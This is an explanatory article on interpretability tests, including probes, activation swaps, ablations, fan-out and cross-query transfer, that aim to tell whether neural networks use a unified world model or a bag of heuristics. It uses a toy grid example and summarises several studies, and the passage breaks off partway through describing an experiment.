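# Empirical tests that separate heuristic ensembles from unified world models in neural networks

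## The two accounts and what each predicts

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit the training data, but nobody specifies how the network should compute those outputs. Two networks can therefore give the same answers about a board game or a street map but compute them in different ways.

Researchers mostly use two accounts to describe how a network reaches its answers. One holds that the network contains a *unified world model*, an internal description of the situation that it computes once and uses to answer many different questions. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces this idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a small-scale model of reality in its head and try out alternatives on it. The rival account holds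 that the network is a *heuristic ensemble*, whose answers come from many narrow rules that each work for only some inputs or questions, with no shared description of the situation behind them. Researchers often call this a "bag of heuristics".

Arithmetic is a well-studied example of such an ensemble. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =" and found neurons that each respond to a pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of a matching set of answers, rather than a single procedure for subtraction. One neuron becomes active when the result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and each raises the score of 158 slightly, so that 158 ends up with the highest score.

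Both accounts could plausibly explain how a network compares lengths. To decide whether 110 cm is more than 1.2 m, a network could convert both to one scale, or it could weigh two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) fitted simple statistical models to one language model's preferences on metric lengths. The true difference on the common scale explained 69% of the variance over all test pairs, and the directions of the two cues explained 82%. For near ties, the figures were 2% and 76%. The 2% is weaker evidence against exact conversion than it looks, because the true difference hardly varies among near ties. The 76% is stronger evidence, because a network that had converted both lengths would have little reason to strongly favour the bigger number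 or the bigger unit.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, make nearly the same distinction in different terms. A "unified factored representation" encodes each important regularity once, reuses it, and keeps independent factors separate. A "fractured entangled representation" handles the regularity case by case or stores it several times.

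*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) found no standard method for telling whether a given network uses a heuristic ensemble or a unified world model, partly because people use "world model" loosely and partly because few experiments would give different results under the two hypotheses.

### The basic tools

Most of the networks studied are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of *tokens* (pieces of words, or moves in a game) and keeps a vector of numbers at each token position, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. At the end, the network turns the vector at the last position into *logits*, one score for each possible next token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The layers consist of *attention heads*, which move information between positions,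 and blocks of *neurons*, each of which computes a single number. The numbers these parts produce for a given input are the network's *activations*.

A *latent variable* is a quantity that is not explicit in the input but that the network may represent, such as the position of a piece after a list of moves. A *query* is any question or prediction task whose answer depends on that variable.

To look for a latent variable, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the variable's value from recorded activations. In an *intervention*, they change activations in the middle of the computation and observe how the outputs change. Nikankin and colleagues, for instance, ran a model on one sum, replaced a single component's activation with its activation from a different sum, and measured how far the probabilities moved towards the other answer. *Ablation* removes or neutralises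 a component. They also froze components at their average value over many arithmetic prompts, and found that about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough to keep the arithmetic working.

### A definition of "world model"

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turned the loose term into something an experimenter can check. They treat the network as a function f from inputs X to outputs Y and cut it at some layer. Call the activations at the cut Z. The function then splits in two: f₁ takes X to Z, and f₂ takes Z to Y. Behind the inputs stands the world W, which produces them through an observation function α. The activations contain a world model M if there is a simple function g from Z to M such that

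φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

where φ maps the world to M directly.

They illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner. W is a living room, X is the camera image, and M is the robot's position on a floor plan. A person could look at the room and mark the robot's position on the plan, and this mapping is φ. Alternatively, one could run the camera image through the first layers of the network and apply g to the activations. If both methods always give the same point on the plan, the activations contain the floor-plan model.

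The definition depends largely on what counts as "simple". Researchers have to choose the permitted functions beforehand, and they usually permit only linear ones, which makes g a linear probe. Without this restriction, a complicated g could perform computation that the network itself had not. Li and colleagues deliberately leave accuracy out of the definition. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and they see little use in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

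The definition alone admits trivial cases, so they add conditions. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function takes the raw input X to M. For example, counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of relations such as country and capital, so a network that receives these counts may carry that map without having learned it. A world model is *emergent* if no simple function recovers M from the output Y. This excludes cases such as sentiment labeling, where we would expect the layer before the label to contain the sentiment.

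Neither condition requires the network to use M. A third condition, *causal*, requires some aspect of the output to follow from M. Formally, let h pick out an aspect A of the output. Then there must be a function φ₂ from M to A such that h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. Fixing the neuron at one value made the network write negative text, and fixing it at another made it write positive text. The neuron determines the tone but not the exact characters. If M determines the whole output, so that f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g, the model is *causally complete*. Li and colleagues think this is possible for small synthetic tasks, such as addition on a clock face, but unlikely ever to occur in ChatGPT.

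A description M can be "causal" in this sense without being "unified". The condition requires only that one aspect of the output follow from M, so a network could meet it by using M for a single query and separate rules for all the others.

### A token on a grid

A small example shows how much accuracy and probing can reveal. A token starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three board, with columns numbered 0 to 2 from left to right and rows numbered 0 to 2 from bottom to top. The network receives a list of moves (left, right, up, down) and one query. A move into the edge leaves the token where it is. There are three possible queries: which column the token is in, how many steps it is from the bottom-left corner, and which moves are legal, meaning they would not run into an edge.

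The *coordinate network* stores two numbers, the column x and the row y. "Right" raises x by one unless x is already 2, and the other moves work in the same way. It computes every answer from these two numbers. The column is x, the distance is x + y, and "right" is legal if x is below 2.

The *rule network* never computes a position. It matches patterns in the list of moves, separately for each query, and it exploits a quirk of small boards: two rights in a row put the token in column 2 wherever it was before, and two lefts put it in column 0. Vertical moves in between make no difference. After such a double the horizontal moves alternate until the next double, so the latest double and the last horizontal move together fix the column. The column query needs four rules:

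| Latest horizontal double | Last horizontal move | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| right-right | right | column 2 |
| right-right | left | column 1 |
| left-left | right | column 1 |
| left-left | left | column 0 |

The start counts as left-left horizontally and down-down vertically. Four more rules are for the legal-moves query, one per direction. For example, "right" is illegal if the latest double is right-right and the last horizontal move was right. The distance query has sixteen rules, one for each pairing of the four horizontal patterns with the four vertical ones, and each stores a number from 0 to 4. That makes 24 rules, and none of them uses the result of another.

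Given the moves right, right, up, left, the coordinate network reaches x = 1 and y = 1, so it outputs column 1, distance 2, and all moves legal. In the rule network, the pattern "right-right, then left" gives column 1, a distance rule for that pattern plus a single "up" gives 2, and none of the four illegality rules fires. The two networks give the same output for every list of moves, of any length, so no test set can separate them by accuracy.

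*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred images over many generations, and the other learned to copy the picture through ordinary gradient training. Changing one particular weight in the Picbreeder network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, while changing weights in the second network mostly distorts the picture incoherently. The comparison proves that networks with identical behaviour can differ internally. It doesn't establish how often this happens in large models, because these networks are tiny and each produces only one image.

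### Why a successful probe settles little

A linear probe on the coordinate network finds x and y immediately. It also succeeds on the rule network. Count each of the four illegality rules as 1 when it fires and 0 when it does not. Then

column = 1 + (right illegal) − (left illegal)

row = 1 + (up illegal) − (down illegal)

and the probe is right every time. Yet the rule network's answers to the column and distance queries make no use of the quantities that the probe has found.

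The extra conditions of Li and colleagues do not remove the problem by themselves. The coordinates count as learned in both networks, because no weighted sum of the moves yields the column. Left-left ends in column 0, left-right in column 1 and right-left in column 0, so a "right" would have to add 1 in second place and nothing in first place. Right-right would then end in column 1, but it ends in column 2. The coordinates also count as emergent, as long as the network gets all three queries and answers one at a time, since "column 1" does not determine the row. A network that only listed legal moves would fail this condition, because the list determines the square. Even the equation for causal completeness holds in the rule network for each query on every ordinary input, simply because the decoded coordinates and the answers are both always correct.

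The equation fails only under intervention. If the "right illegal" rule is switched on while the token is in the centre, the probe reads column 2 and the list of legal moves changes to match, but the column query still returns 1 and the distance query still returns 2. Li and colleagues therefore advise testing the causal equation on activations that no normal input produces. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent under observation but differ under intervention.

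Trained networks carry information that their task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one set of encoders, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to read the tense of other sentences from the encoders' vectors. For one common type of encoder, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% when the encoder had trained on the same amount of unfiltered data. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with, but in synthetic experiments the encoders also picked up properties that the experimenters had added to the data as random noise. The encoders were small and older than the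 transformers now in use, but the results are enough to show that a network does not necessarily use the information a probe can read from it.

*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* explains a further problem with powerful probes. If the activations hold only a compressed copy of the move list, a probe with its own hidden layer might learn to replay the moves and work out the position itself, so its accuracy would not show that the network had done so. Restricting probes to linear functions prevents this, but a linear probe can still detect information that the network doesn't use.

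For these reasons, both philosophers and engineers now ask for more than a correlation. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, follow a line of work holding that an internal state represents something only if it plays a causal role in the relevant behaviour and helps explain why that behaviour succeeds. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes "causal probing", which tests for such a causal role by finding a variable with a probe, intervening on it and measuring the effect on behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still advise readers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

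### Two ends of a range

The coordinate network and the rule network are extremes, and many designs lie between them. For example, a network could compute the column once, use it for the column and legal-moves queries, and keep the sixteen separate rules for distance. Li and colleagues expect mixtures in practice. Real networks satisfy the paper's equations only approximately. In an appendix, Li and colleagues interpret an approximate fit as evidence for a world model that explains part of the behaviour, and say that miscellaneous heuristics may be responsible for the rest. They cite an Othello-playing network as an example. They also allow for *local* world models, which operate only on some kinds of input, and suspect that general-purpose systems will have local models at best.

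Beckmann and Queloz reach a similar view from philosophy. They would ask which mechanisms a single model uses for a given task, rather than whether language models as a class have understanding. Kumar and colleagues call a perfectly unified representation an ideal that may not be attainable. At the other end of the range, some researchers hold that networks consist only of heuristics.

World models also differ in how many questions they can be used to answer. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes computer scientist Jacob Andreas's scale, which runs from a lookup table through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the planets) to a full simulator. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. The coordinate network has a map in this sense, plus a rule for updating it.

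Four tests could place a network on the range between a heuristic ensemble and a unified world model, and the grid shows what result to expect from each test at the two ends. *Fan-out* means that many different computations use one represented latent variable. In the coordinate network, x feeds all three queries, while each rule in the rule network feeds at most one.

*Consistency across queries* is whether a network's answers still agree with each other after an intervention. If x is changed from 1 to 2 while the token is in the middle row, the coordinate network should output column 2, distance 3, and "right" as illegal, and its answers for "up" and "down" should stay the same. In the rule network, any single change alters only one kind of answer, which then conflicts with the others.

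In an ablation test, freezing x at 1 makes the coordinate network err on all three queries, on the same six squares outside the middle column. Deleting the "right illegal" rule from the rule network causes errors only on the legal-moves query, on the three squares at the right edge. The *degradation curve*, which plots performance against the number of ablated components, should look different for the two networks.

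The last test uses a *held-out combination*, an input whose parts all occurred in training but never together. Suppose the token never reached the top-right corner during training. A network that has learned to add the token's coordinates still computes the distance there correctly, as 2 + 2. The rule network has no distance rule for that pair of coordinates, although its other rules work as well there as they do elsewhere.

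A network could fail this test for more than one reason. It might compute shared coordinates and then look up the distance in a table of nine entries, one of which training never filled. Or it might have unified its data around the wrong regularity. Lehman and Stanley point out that between −1 and 1 the function |x| is indistinguishable from a repeating triangle wave. A network that learned the wave would be fully unified but wrong everywhere outside that range.

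| Test | Unified world model | Heuristic ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out: how many computations read the same variable? | Many queries draw on one represented variable | Each query draws on its own rules, or on its own copy of the variable |
| Consistency: what does one intervention change? | All dependent answers move to the values that fit the new state, and independent answers stay put | Some dependent answers move and others keep their old values |
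| Ablation: how does performance fall? | Damage to the shared variable hurts many queries together, often steeply | Damage stays local to some queries and inputs, and losses build up gradually |
| New combinations: what happens when familiar parts meet for the first time? | Performance holds up, provided the steps that read the variable are general too | Performance falls wherever no existing rule covers the combination |

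## Whether one latent variable feeds many computations

Researchers measure fan-out by changing one latent variable inside a network and counting how many different answers change. The test has five steps.

1. Choose an input that fixes the variable's value, and several queries whose answers depend on that value. Check that the network answers them correctly.
2. Find a representation of the variable in the activations, such as a direction in the residual stream.
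3. Replace the current value with another one and leave the rest of the activations alone.
4. Keep the input and the replacement the same, and vary only the query.
5. Count the queries for which the network now gives the answer that fits the new value.

Suppose there are n queries and the replacement changes the value from s to t. Write aᵢ(t) for the correct answer to query i when the variable has the value t, and yᵢ for the network's answer after the replacement. Then

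fan-out score = (number of queries with yᵢ = aᵢ(t)) / n

In the grid example, changing x from 1 to 2 in the coordinate network gives 3 out of 3, while switching on a single rule in the rule network gives at most 1 out of 3.

The criterion is strict because an answer counts only if it is correct for the new value. Few of the many disturbances that stop a network from answering "Paris" will make it answer "Beijing" instead. Interpreting a high score still requires some controls.

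Researchers should repeat the replacement along random directions, with a change of the same size. If the random changes alter the answers as often, the direction they found has no special role. They should also test unrelated queries to check for general damage. If the network can no longer add 2 and 3 after a swap of France for China, the swap has probably done such damage.

Some of the queries should also have played no part in finding the direction. If someone trains a probe only on prompts about capitals, the direction may stand for "the capital is Paris" and not for "the country is France". A swap along it would then change the capital but leave the currency and the continent as they were. (Separate copies of a variable can also mimic fan-out, if one swap changes them all.)

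### Stich's argument about beliefs

The idea behind the test comes from philosophy. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stephen Stich argued that beliefs differ from the lower-level states that the mind uses for jobs such as parsing sentences. Combined with suitable other beliefs, almost any belief can lead to almost any conclusion, whereas the lower-level states feed only a few specialised processes.

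His example is grammar. Suppose the part of your mind that processes language stores a certain grammatical rule, and you believe that if this rule is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule can't combine with your beliefs. If you also believed the rule, perhaps after reading about it, you would probably draw the conclusion.

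Stich was writing about people, but his contrast also applies to neural networks. A variable that works like a belief should be available for many kinds of queries, including unusual ones, while one that works like the stored rule should affect only one or two tasks.

### Changing one intermediate step

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a simple version of the intervention on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The researchers replaced internal features that represent Texas with features for California, and the model then answered "Sacramento". So it computes the state as an intermediate step and uses it for the answer. But with only one query, this result fits both accounts, because a heuristic ensemble could contain a "state" variable that it uses only for capitals.

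Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied the same replacement to several queries. "Global workspace" is a neuroscience term for a shared store of information that many processes can read. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first used a method called the *Jacobian lens* to find a direction for each concept that did not depend on the queries they wanted to test.

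A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it describes how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would change the residual stream at the last layer. Write h(ℓ, t) for the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The lens for layer ℓ is the average

J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

over all positions t, all positions t′ at or after t, and 1,000 passages of general text. The averaging is important. On a single prompt, the derivative mixes the general tendency of an activation to make the model output some word with the particular use that this prompt makes of the activation. Averaging over many contexts isolates the general tendency.

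To read an activation h, they multiply it by J(ℓ) and then apply the model's own final step, in which a matrix W turns the residual stream into logits:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, giving a ranked list of words. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row of W J(ℓ), which is also a direction in the residual stream. Pushing along the "France" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "France" now or later.

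Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labelled examples, and it measures causal effects instead of correlations. The older *logit lens* applies W directly, without J(ℓ). It gives mostly unreadable lists in earlier layers, and swaps along its directions redirected the model's answers less often.

For a swap, they put the source direction and the target direction side by side in a matrix V. They then compute how much of each the activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and write the result back:

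c = V⁺h

h(new) = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and σ swaps the two entries of c. An activation that contains 5 units of France and 1 of China contains 1 unit of France and 5 of China after the swap. The part of the activation at right angles to both directions stays the same.

Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it shows up in the lens in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 two-step prompts like this one, the expected new answer ranked first after the swap in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and for Opus 4.5, and in 54% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

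The "ant" direction might already contain a little of "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer. A check for this compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. The intermediate swaps took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. If they had worked by inserting the answer, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth. So the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number of legs.

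### One country, several questions

The fan-out experiment used prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". The researchers made the same swap for every prompt, replacing France with China at every token position across a band of middle layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, reports that the model answered four queries with "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan".

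The larger version covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four queries and four members, giving twelve ordered pairs of members to swap and 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 trials in total. The answer that fitted the new value came first in 76 trials (about 40%), and in 101 (about 53%) when the swap was twice as strong.

Random interference would rarely produce exactly the right new answer, so 40% is a substantial effect. It is still far below what we would expect if the researchers had perfectly located a shared variable. Much of the gap may come from errors in locating it. The swaps failed mostly where the source concept's direction was weak in the activations, leaving little to swap out. Countries had the strongest directions and swapped most reliably, while number words had the weakest and swapped poorly. To explain the result for number words, Gurnee and colleagues suggest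 that the model may compute with small numbers somewhere else, or that its working representation of a number may not line up with the direction for the number's name.

The total of 76 also doesn't show how the successes were distributed across the 48 different swaps, each of which was tested on four queries. If 19 swaps changed all four answers and the other 29 changed none, that would be strong evidence for shared variables. If most swaps changed one or two answers, the results would fit a heuristic ensemble fairly well. The successes were concentrated among the countries, which makes swaps that changed all four answers more likely there.

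Anthropic concludes from the France example that all four queries use one shared representation, because if each query had its own copy, the swap should have changed at most one answer. This conclusion follows only if the edit reaches a single copy, and a swap at every token position and across many layers could reach several.

### Where the influence stops

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues used the language of a passage, a variable that the model needs for very different tasks. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that did not name its language, followed by one of several tasks. Then they swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question.

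| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Is there a switch of language? (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

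Across eight passages, answers to questions about the language followed the swap on essentially every trial. The swap hardly affected continuing the passage or spotting the foreign sentence. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all conditions, so its presence there did not indicate whether the task used it.

The unchanged tasks are a useful control, since a swap that had simply damaged the model would probably have spoiled the Spanish prose too. They also show that the variable behind the "Spanish" direction feeds several computations, but not every one that depends on the language. Continuing a Spanish text depends on the language as much as naming a Spanish author does, yet the model must have got the language from some other representation to continue the text.

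The split was sharper with line lengths. The model read a passage with line breaks at a regular width, then either continued the text, stated how many characters a line had, or gave the first letter of that number. While it continued the text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the question asked for the count, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. It also changed the first-letter answer from "F" to "S". Eleven passages gave the same overall pattern. This is close to Stich's contrast, but within one network and for a single quantity. One representation of the line length serves a narrow task, and another appears when a question requires it and can then feed further steps.

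### How widely the directions connect

If many computations use a variable, many parts of the network should be able to read its direction. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this in the weights by feeding single unit-length directions into the next layer's block of neurons and comparing the output size with that for random directions. In the early layers, the lens directions had about the same effect as random ones. Their effect rose to roughly ten times as large in the middle layers and fell again near the end. The effect of the directions that individual neurons write to stayed near the random level throughout.

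The results for attention heads were similar. About 1% of the heads in the middle layers copied lens directions from one token position to another strongly and without mixing them up. The researchers found no comparably distinctive group of heads when they applied the same random rotation to all the lens directions, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. When they switched off the selected heads, 67% of the lens's top 25 words survived in the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off equally many random heads.

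Anthropic reports that these directions have many more components reading from or writing to them than ordinary directions do, roughly a hundred times as many in some places.

The figures for reading are somewhat weaker evidence because the lens selects directions by their effect on the later layers, so we would expect those layers to respond to them more than to random ones. This objection applies less to the figures for writing, because the lens formula doesn't involve the earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues note that their measure of the neuron blocks is only approximate, because the real response depends on what else the activation contains. A connection shows only that a component could use the variable, so the swaps are needed to show that it does.

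### What survives without these directions

The *J-space* is the set of activations that are sums of at most k lens directions with no negative coefficients, where k is usually 25 or less. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of its variance.

To suppress it, they removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token position over a band of layers. They spared any word among the model's ten most likely outputs at that point, so that the ablation would target intermediate steps and not the answer. Widening the band made the ablation stronger.

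Under the heaviest ablation, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero. It also dropped well below an intact Haiku 4.5 on translation, summarisation, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets, and trivia questions (TriviaQA). But it kept nearly all of its performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and grammaticality, finding the odd one out, and extracting answers from a text. At most positions in ordinary text, its next-token predictions changed much less than its answers to the two-step questions did.

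The ablation removes many variables at once, so it can't show that any one of them feeds many computations. It does show that the model keeps a large share of its abilities without them. On school maths problems, the ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that written steps replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

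### Seven questions about a flag

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, ran the fan-out test on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. They showed it a picture of a national flag, so the input never contained the country's name. They then asked for seven things: the country, its three-letter code, capital, currency code, continent, internet domain and calling code.

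The simple two-direction swap did not work well here. Given a Canadian flag and a swap from Canada to Australia, the model named the country as Australia but still gave the capital as Ottawa. Huang and Wang therefore described each country with a set of words. They built some sets from forms of the country's name, such as "Canada", "Canadian" and the Chinese word for Canada. They built others with a search that adds one word at a time to rebuild the difference between the country's activation and the average for other countries. For Canada, the search also picked "maple".

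They then ran the model on the target country's flag and copied over the part of the activation that lay along the chosen directions:

h(new) = (I − P) h(source) + P h(target)

P projects an activation onto the directions for both countries, and I − P keeps everything else. With 25 words per country, the model now output "Canberra".

Across 51 pairs of countries, the country's name changed to match the replacement nearly every time, regardless of the set of words used. The other six answers depended more on the set. Forms of the country's name redirected them less reliably, while the larger sets from the search redirected most of them. Calling codes remained the least reliable. In one case, replacing Ireland with Tunisia changed the capital from Dublin to Tunis and the currency code from EUR to TND, but the internet domain and calling code did not change to Tunisia's.

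The average success rate over the seven questions also rose with the broader sets in all nine models tested, which came from three families. So the same set of directions influences many kinds of answer.

A weakness of this design is that the copied activations come from a run in which the model saw the target flag and received the same question. In a run on the Tunisian flag with a question about the capital, the later layers already hold "Tunis". Huang and Wang kept the answer words out of the search, but the directions for different words overlap, so some of the answer could still be copied along with the country. Copying the whole activation produced the target country's answer for every target and question, as we would expect when the later layers simply continue from the copied run. The swap by Gurnee and colleagues avoids this problem because it only exchanges two amounts already in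 the activation.

On the capital question, five words per country from the search redirected nearly every answer, while about eight forms of the country's name redirected fewer than half, so the number of directions alone doesn't explain the result. A stricter comparison would use random sets of the same size, with values copied from the same target run.

They also tested how far the capital answer depends on the country directions. When the model saw a plain grey image instead of the flag, copying in the country part of the activation from the flag run restored the correct capital in about 85% of cases (with 35 words per country). But the same part both restored the answer when copied in and spoiled it when removed from the ordinary run in only 15% of cases. The model can therefore work out a capital from these directions, but it usually has another way to find the answer. Within each family,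 the larger models depended on these directions less.

### Does the lens favour variables with names?

The Jacobian lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it can find a variable only if some token names it. A swap might fail because no token names the variable the model actually uses, leading researchers to underestimate fan-out. Researchers might also test only variables that people often talk about, such as countries, and overestimate how common fan-out is across the network.

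Gurnee and colleagues accept the first problem and think it explains part of their failures. A concept such as "prompt injection" shows up only as two separate words. They also broke activations down into features using a method that doesn't rely on the vocabulary. In the early middle layers, neurons responded even more strongly to the features closest to the lens directions than to the lens directions themselves. They take this as a sign that the lens only partly captures the shared representations.

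They also tested whether the nameable part of a representation is responsible for its effect on the model's answers. For each intermediate concept, they built a direction without the lens by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracting the average over all the concepts. The nameable part, which lens directions could reproduce, usually held only 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping this part redirected 61% of answers over 90 prompts, while swapping the much larger remainder redirected 28%. When they held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, so that the remainder could not act through them, swapping the remainder redirected only 6%.

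This is good evidence that the lens finds the part of the representation that matters for these questions. However, all the concepts had names, so the result isn't evidence about variables without names. The lens may miss such variables. In the line-length experiment, the model clearly kept track of the width while it continued the text, but the lens showed no trace of it.

Work outside Anthropic supports both sides. Huang and Wang got better control by going beyond the country's name, so the name covers only part of what the model uses. They also describe *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Kawada and Kellis studied whether a model accepts an answer that someone supplies. Kawada and Kellis split activations into a part that the lens could reconstruct and a remainder, then swapped each part between runs in which the model accepted the answer and runs in which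 it didn't. Swapping the lens part didn't change the acceptance rate, but swapping the remainder reduced it. So at least one variable that affects behaviour seems to lie mostly outside the space of single words.

Variables with long names are easier to handle than variables with no ready name. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong and colleagues (2026) run each candidate name through a fixed prompt and use the resulting activation to represent the whole concept, which allows swaps between multi-token names. Gurnee and colleagues have their own extension for phrases. Neither method helps when a variable has no ready name, and Huang and Wang note that even their larger sets of words only partly describe an object's shape or texture.

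Gurnee and colleagues also consider that the bias may lie in the model rather than the lens. A language model can act only by producing tokens, so training may favour shared variables in a form close to words. If so, they expect that models that also generate images could develop shared visual variables.

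## Shared variable or separate copies

A network can pass the fan-out test without sharing anything. A *copies network*, for example, keeps three separate records of the token's column on the grid, one for each query, and each query reads only its own record. The three records always agree because the network computes each from the same list of moves. A researcher who looks for "the column" in the activations will therefore tend to find all three at once.

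Let the copies lie along three perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and u₃, each of length one. With the token in column x, the activation is

h = x·u₁ + x·u₂ + x·u₃ + (everything else)

A common way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation over many inputs with x = 1 from the average over many inputs with x = 2. If everything else balances out, the result is u₁ + u₂ + u₃. Adding it to an activation with x = 1 raises all three copies to 2, so all three answers change and the fan-out score is 3 out of 3, even though the copies are separate. Linear probes have a similar problem. A probe can read the column correctly using any weights on the copies that add up to one, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours equal weights.

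The swap of France for China is open to the same doubt.

### Finding the direction with one query

The *cross-query transfer test* is stricter. Researchers find a direction using only query A, intervene along it, and measure the effect on query B. The answer to B changes to fit the new value if both queries read one variable, but stays the same if each reads its own copy.

It is safer to choose the direction by its effect on the answer to query A than by averaging activations recorded while the network answers A. If the query comes after the moves, the network may already have updated all three copies, and the averages would again give u₁ + u₂ + u₃. One way to choose by effect is to search for the smallest change in activations that turns "column 1" into "column 2". In the copies network, this change lies along u₁ alone, because also moving along u₂ or u₃ would make it larger without helping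 to change the answer.

For a token in the centre of the board, the correct answers are column 1, distance 2 and "right" as a legal move. Each edit below changes the column from 1 to 2, and each cell lists the answers to the column, distance and legal-moves queries after the edit.

| Query used to find the edit | Coordinate network | Copies network |
|---|---|---|
| Column | 2, 3, "right" illegal | 2, 2, "right" legal |
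| Distance | 2, 3, "right" illegal | 1, 3, "right" legal |
| Legal moves | 2, 3, "right" illegal | 1, 2, "right" illegal |

For each network, six of the nine answers are to a query that was not used to find the edit. The coordinate network gets all six right for the new column, and the copies network gets none right. If a network used one column variable for the column and legal-moves queries but separate rules for distance, edits would transfer only between the column and legal-moves queries.

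A failed transfer has other possible causes. The smallest change might act directly on the output "column 2" and bypass the variable. Or the network might compute the column once and then copy it to three places for later layers to read. An edit would then change all three answers if made before the copying but only one if made after, so researchers should repeat the test at several layers.

### A map that doesn't help with a new task

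In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) studied transfer between tasks without intervening on activations. They call a representation *inert* for a task if it can be decoded but plays no causal role in the model's response, and *flexibly deployable* if the model can use it outside the context that produced it.

Lepori and colleagues assigned unrelated common words to the squares of a 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid, took a random walk over the grid, and gave the model the resulting list of words. They also arranged 16 or 25 words in a line and gave the model random pairs of neighbours. Earlier research had found that a model's vectors for the words gradually come to mirror the hidden layout. Lepori and colleagues reproduced this in four open models: Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo-2-13b.

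They measured the match in two ways, after averaging each word's vectors over a stretch of the walk. *Dirichlet energy* is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. *Distance correlation* compares the distances between vectors with the number of steps between squares.

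In the first experiment, the models only had to name a valid next word. They did this reliably when the walk was in their own unfinished reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message, where a few other tokens separated it from the answer. Both measures of the map were about equal in the two conditions, so a worse map can't explain the difference.

The second experiment used a task called *Adaptive World Modeling*. After the walk, the prompt gave example pairs of words that followed a hidden rule, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The rules were one step down, two steps down and, on the larger grid, two steps down and one across. Most prompts contained ten examples, but those for the two-step rule on the 4-by-4 grid contained six because that grid has only eight valid pairs. Each condition covered 1,000 assignments of words to squares.

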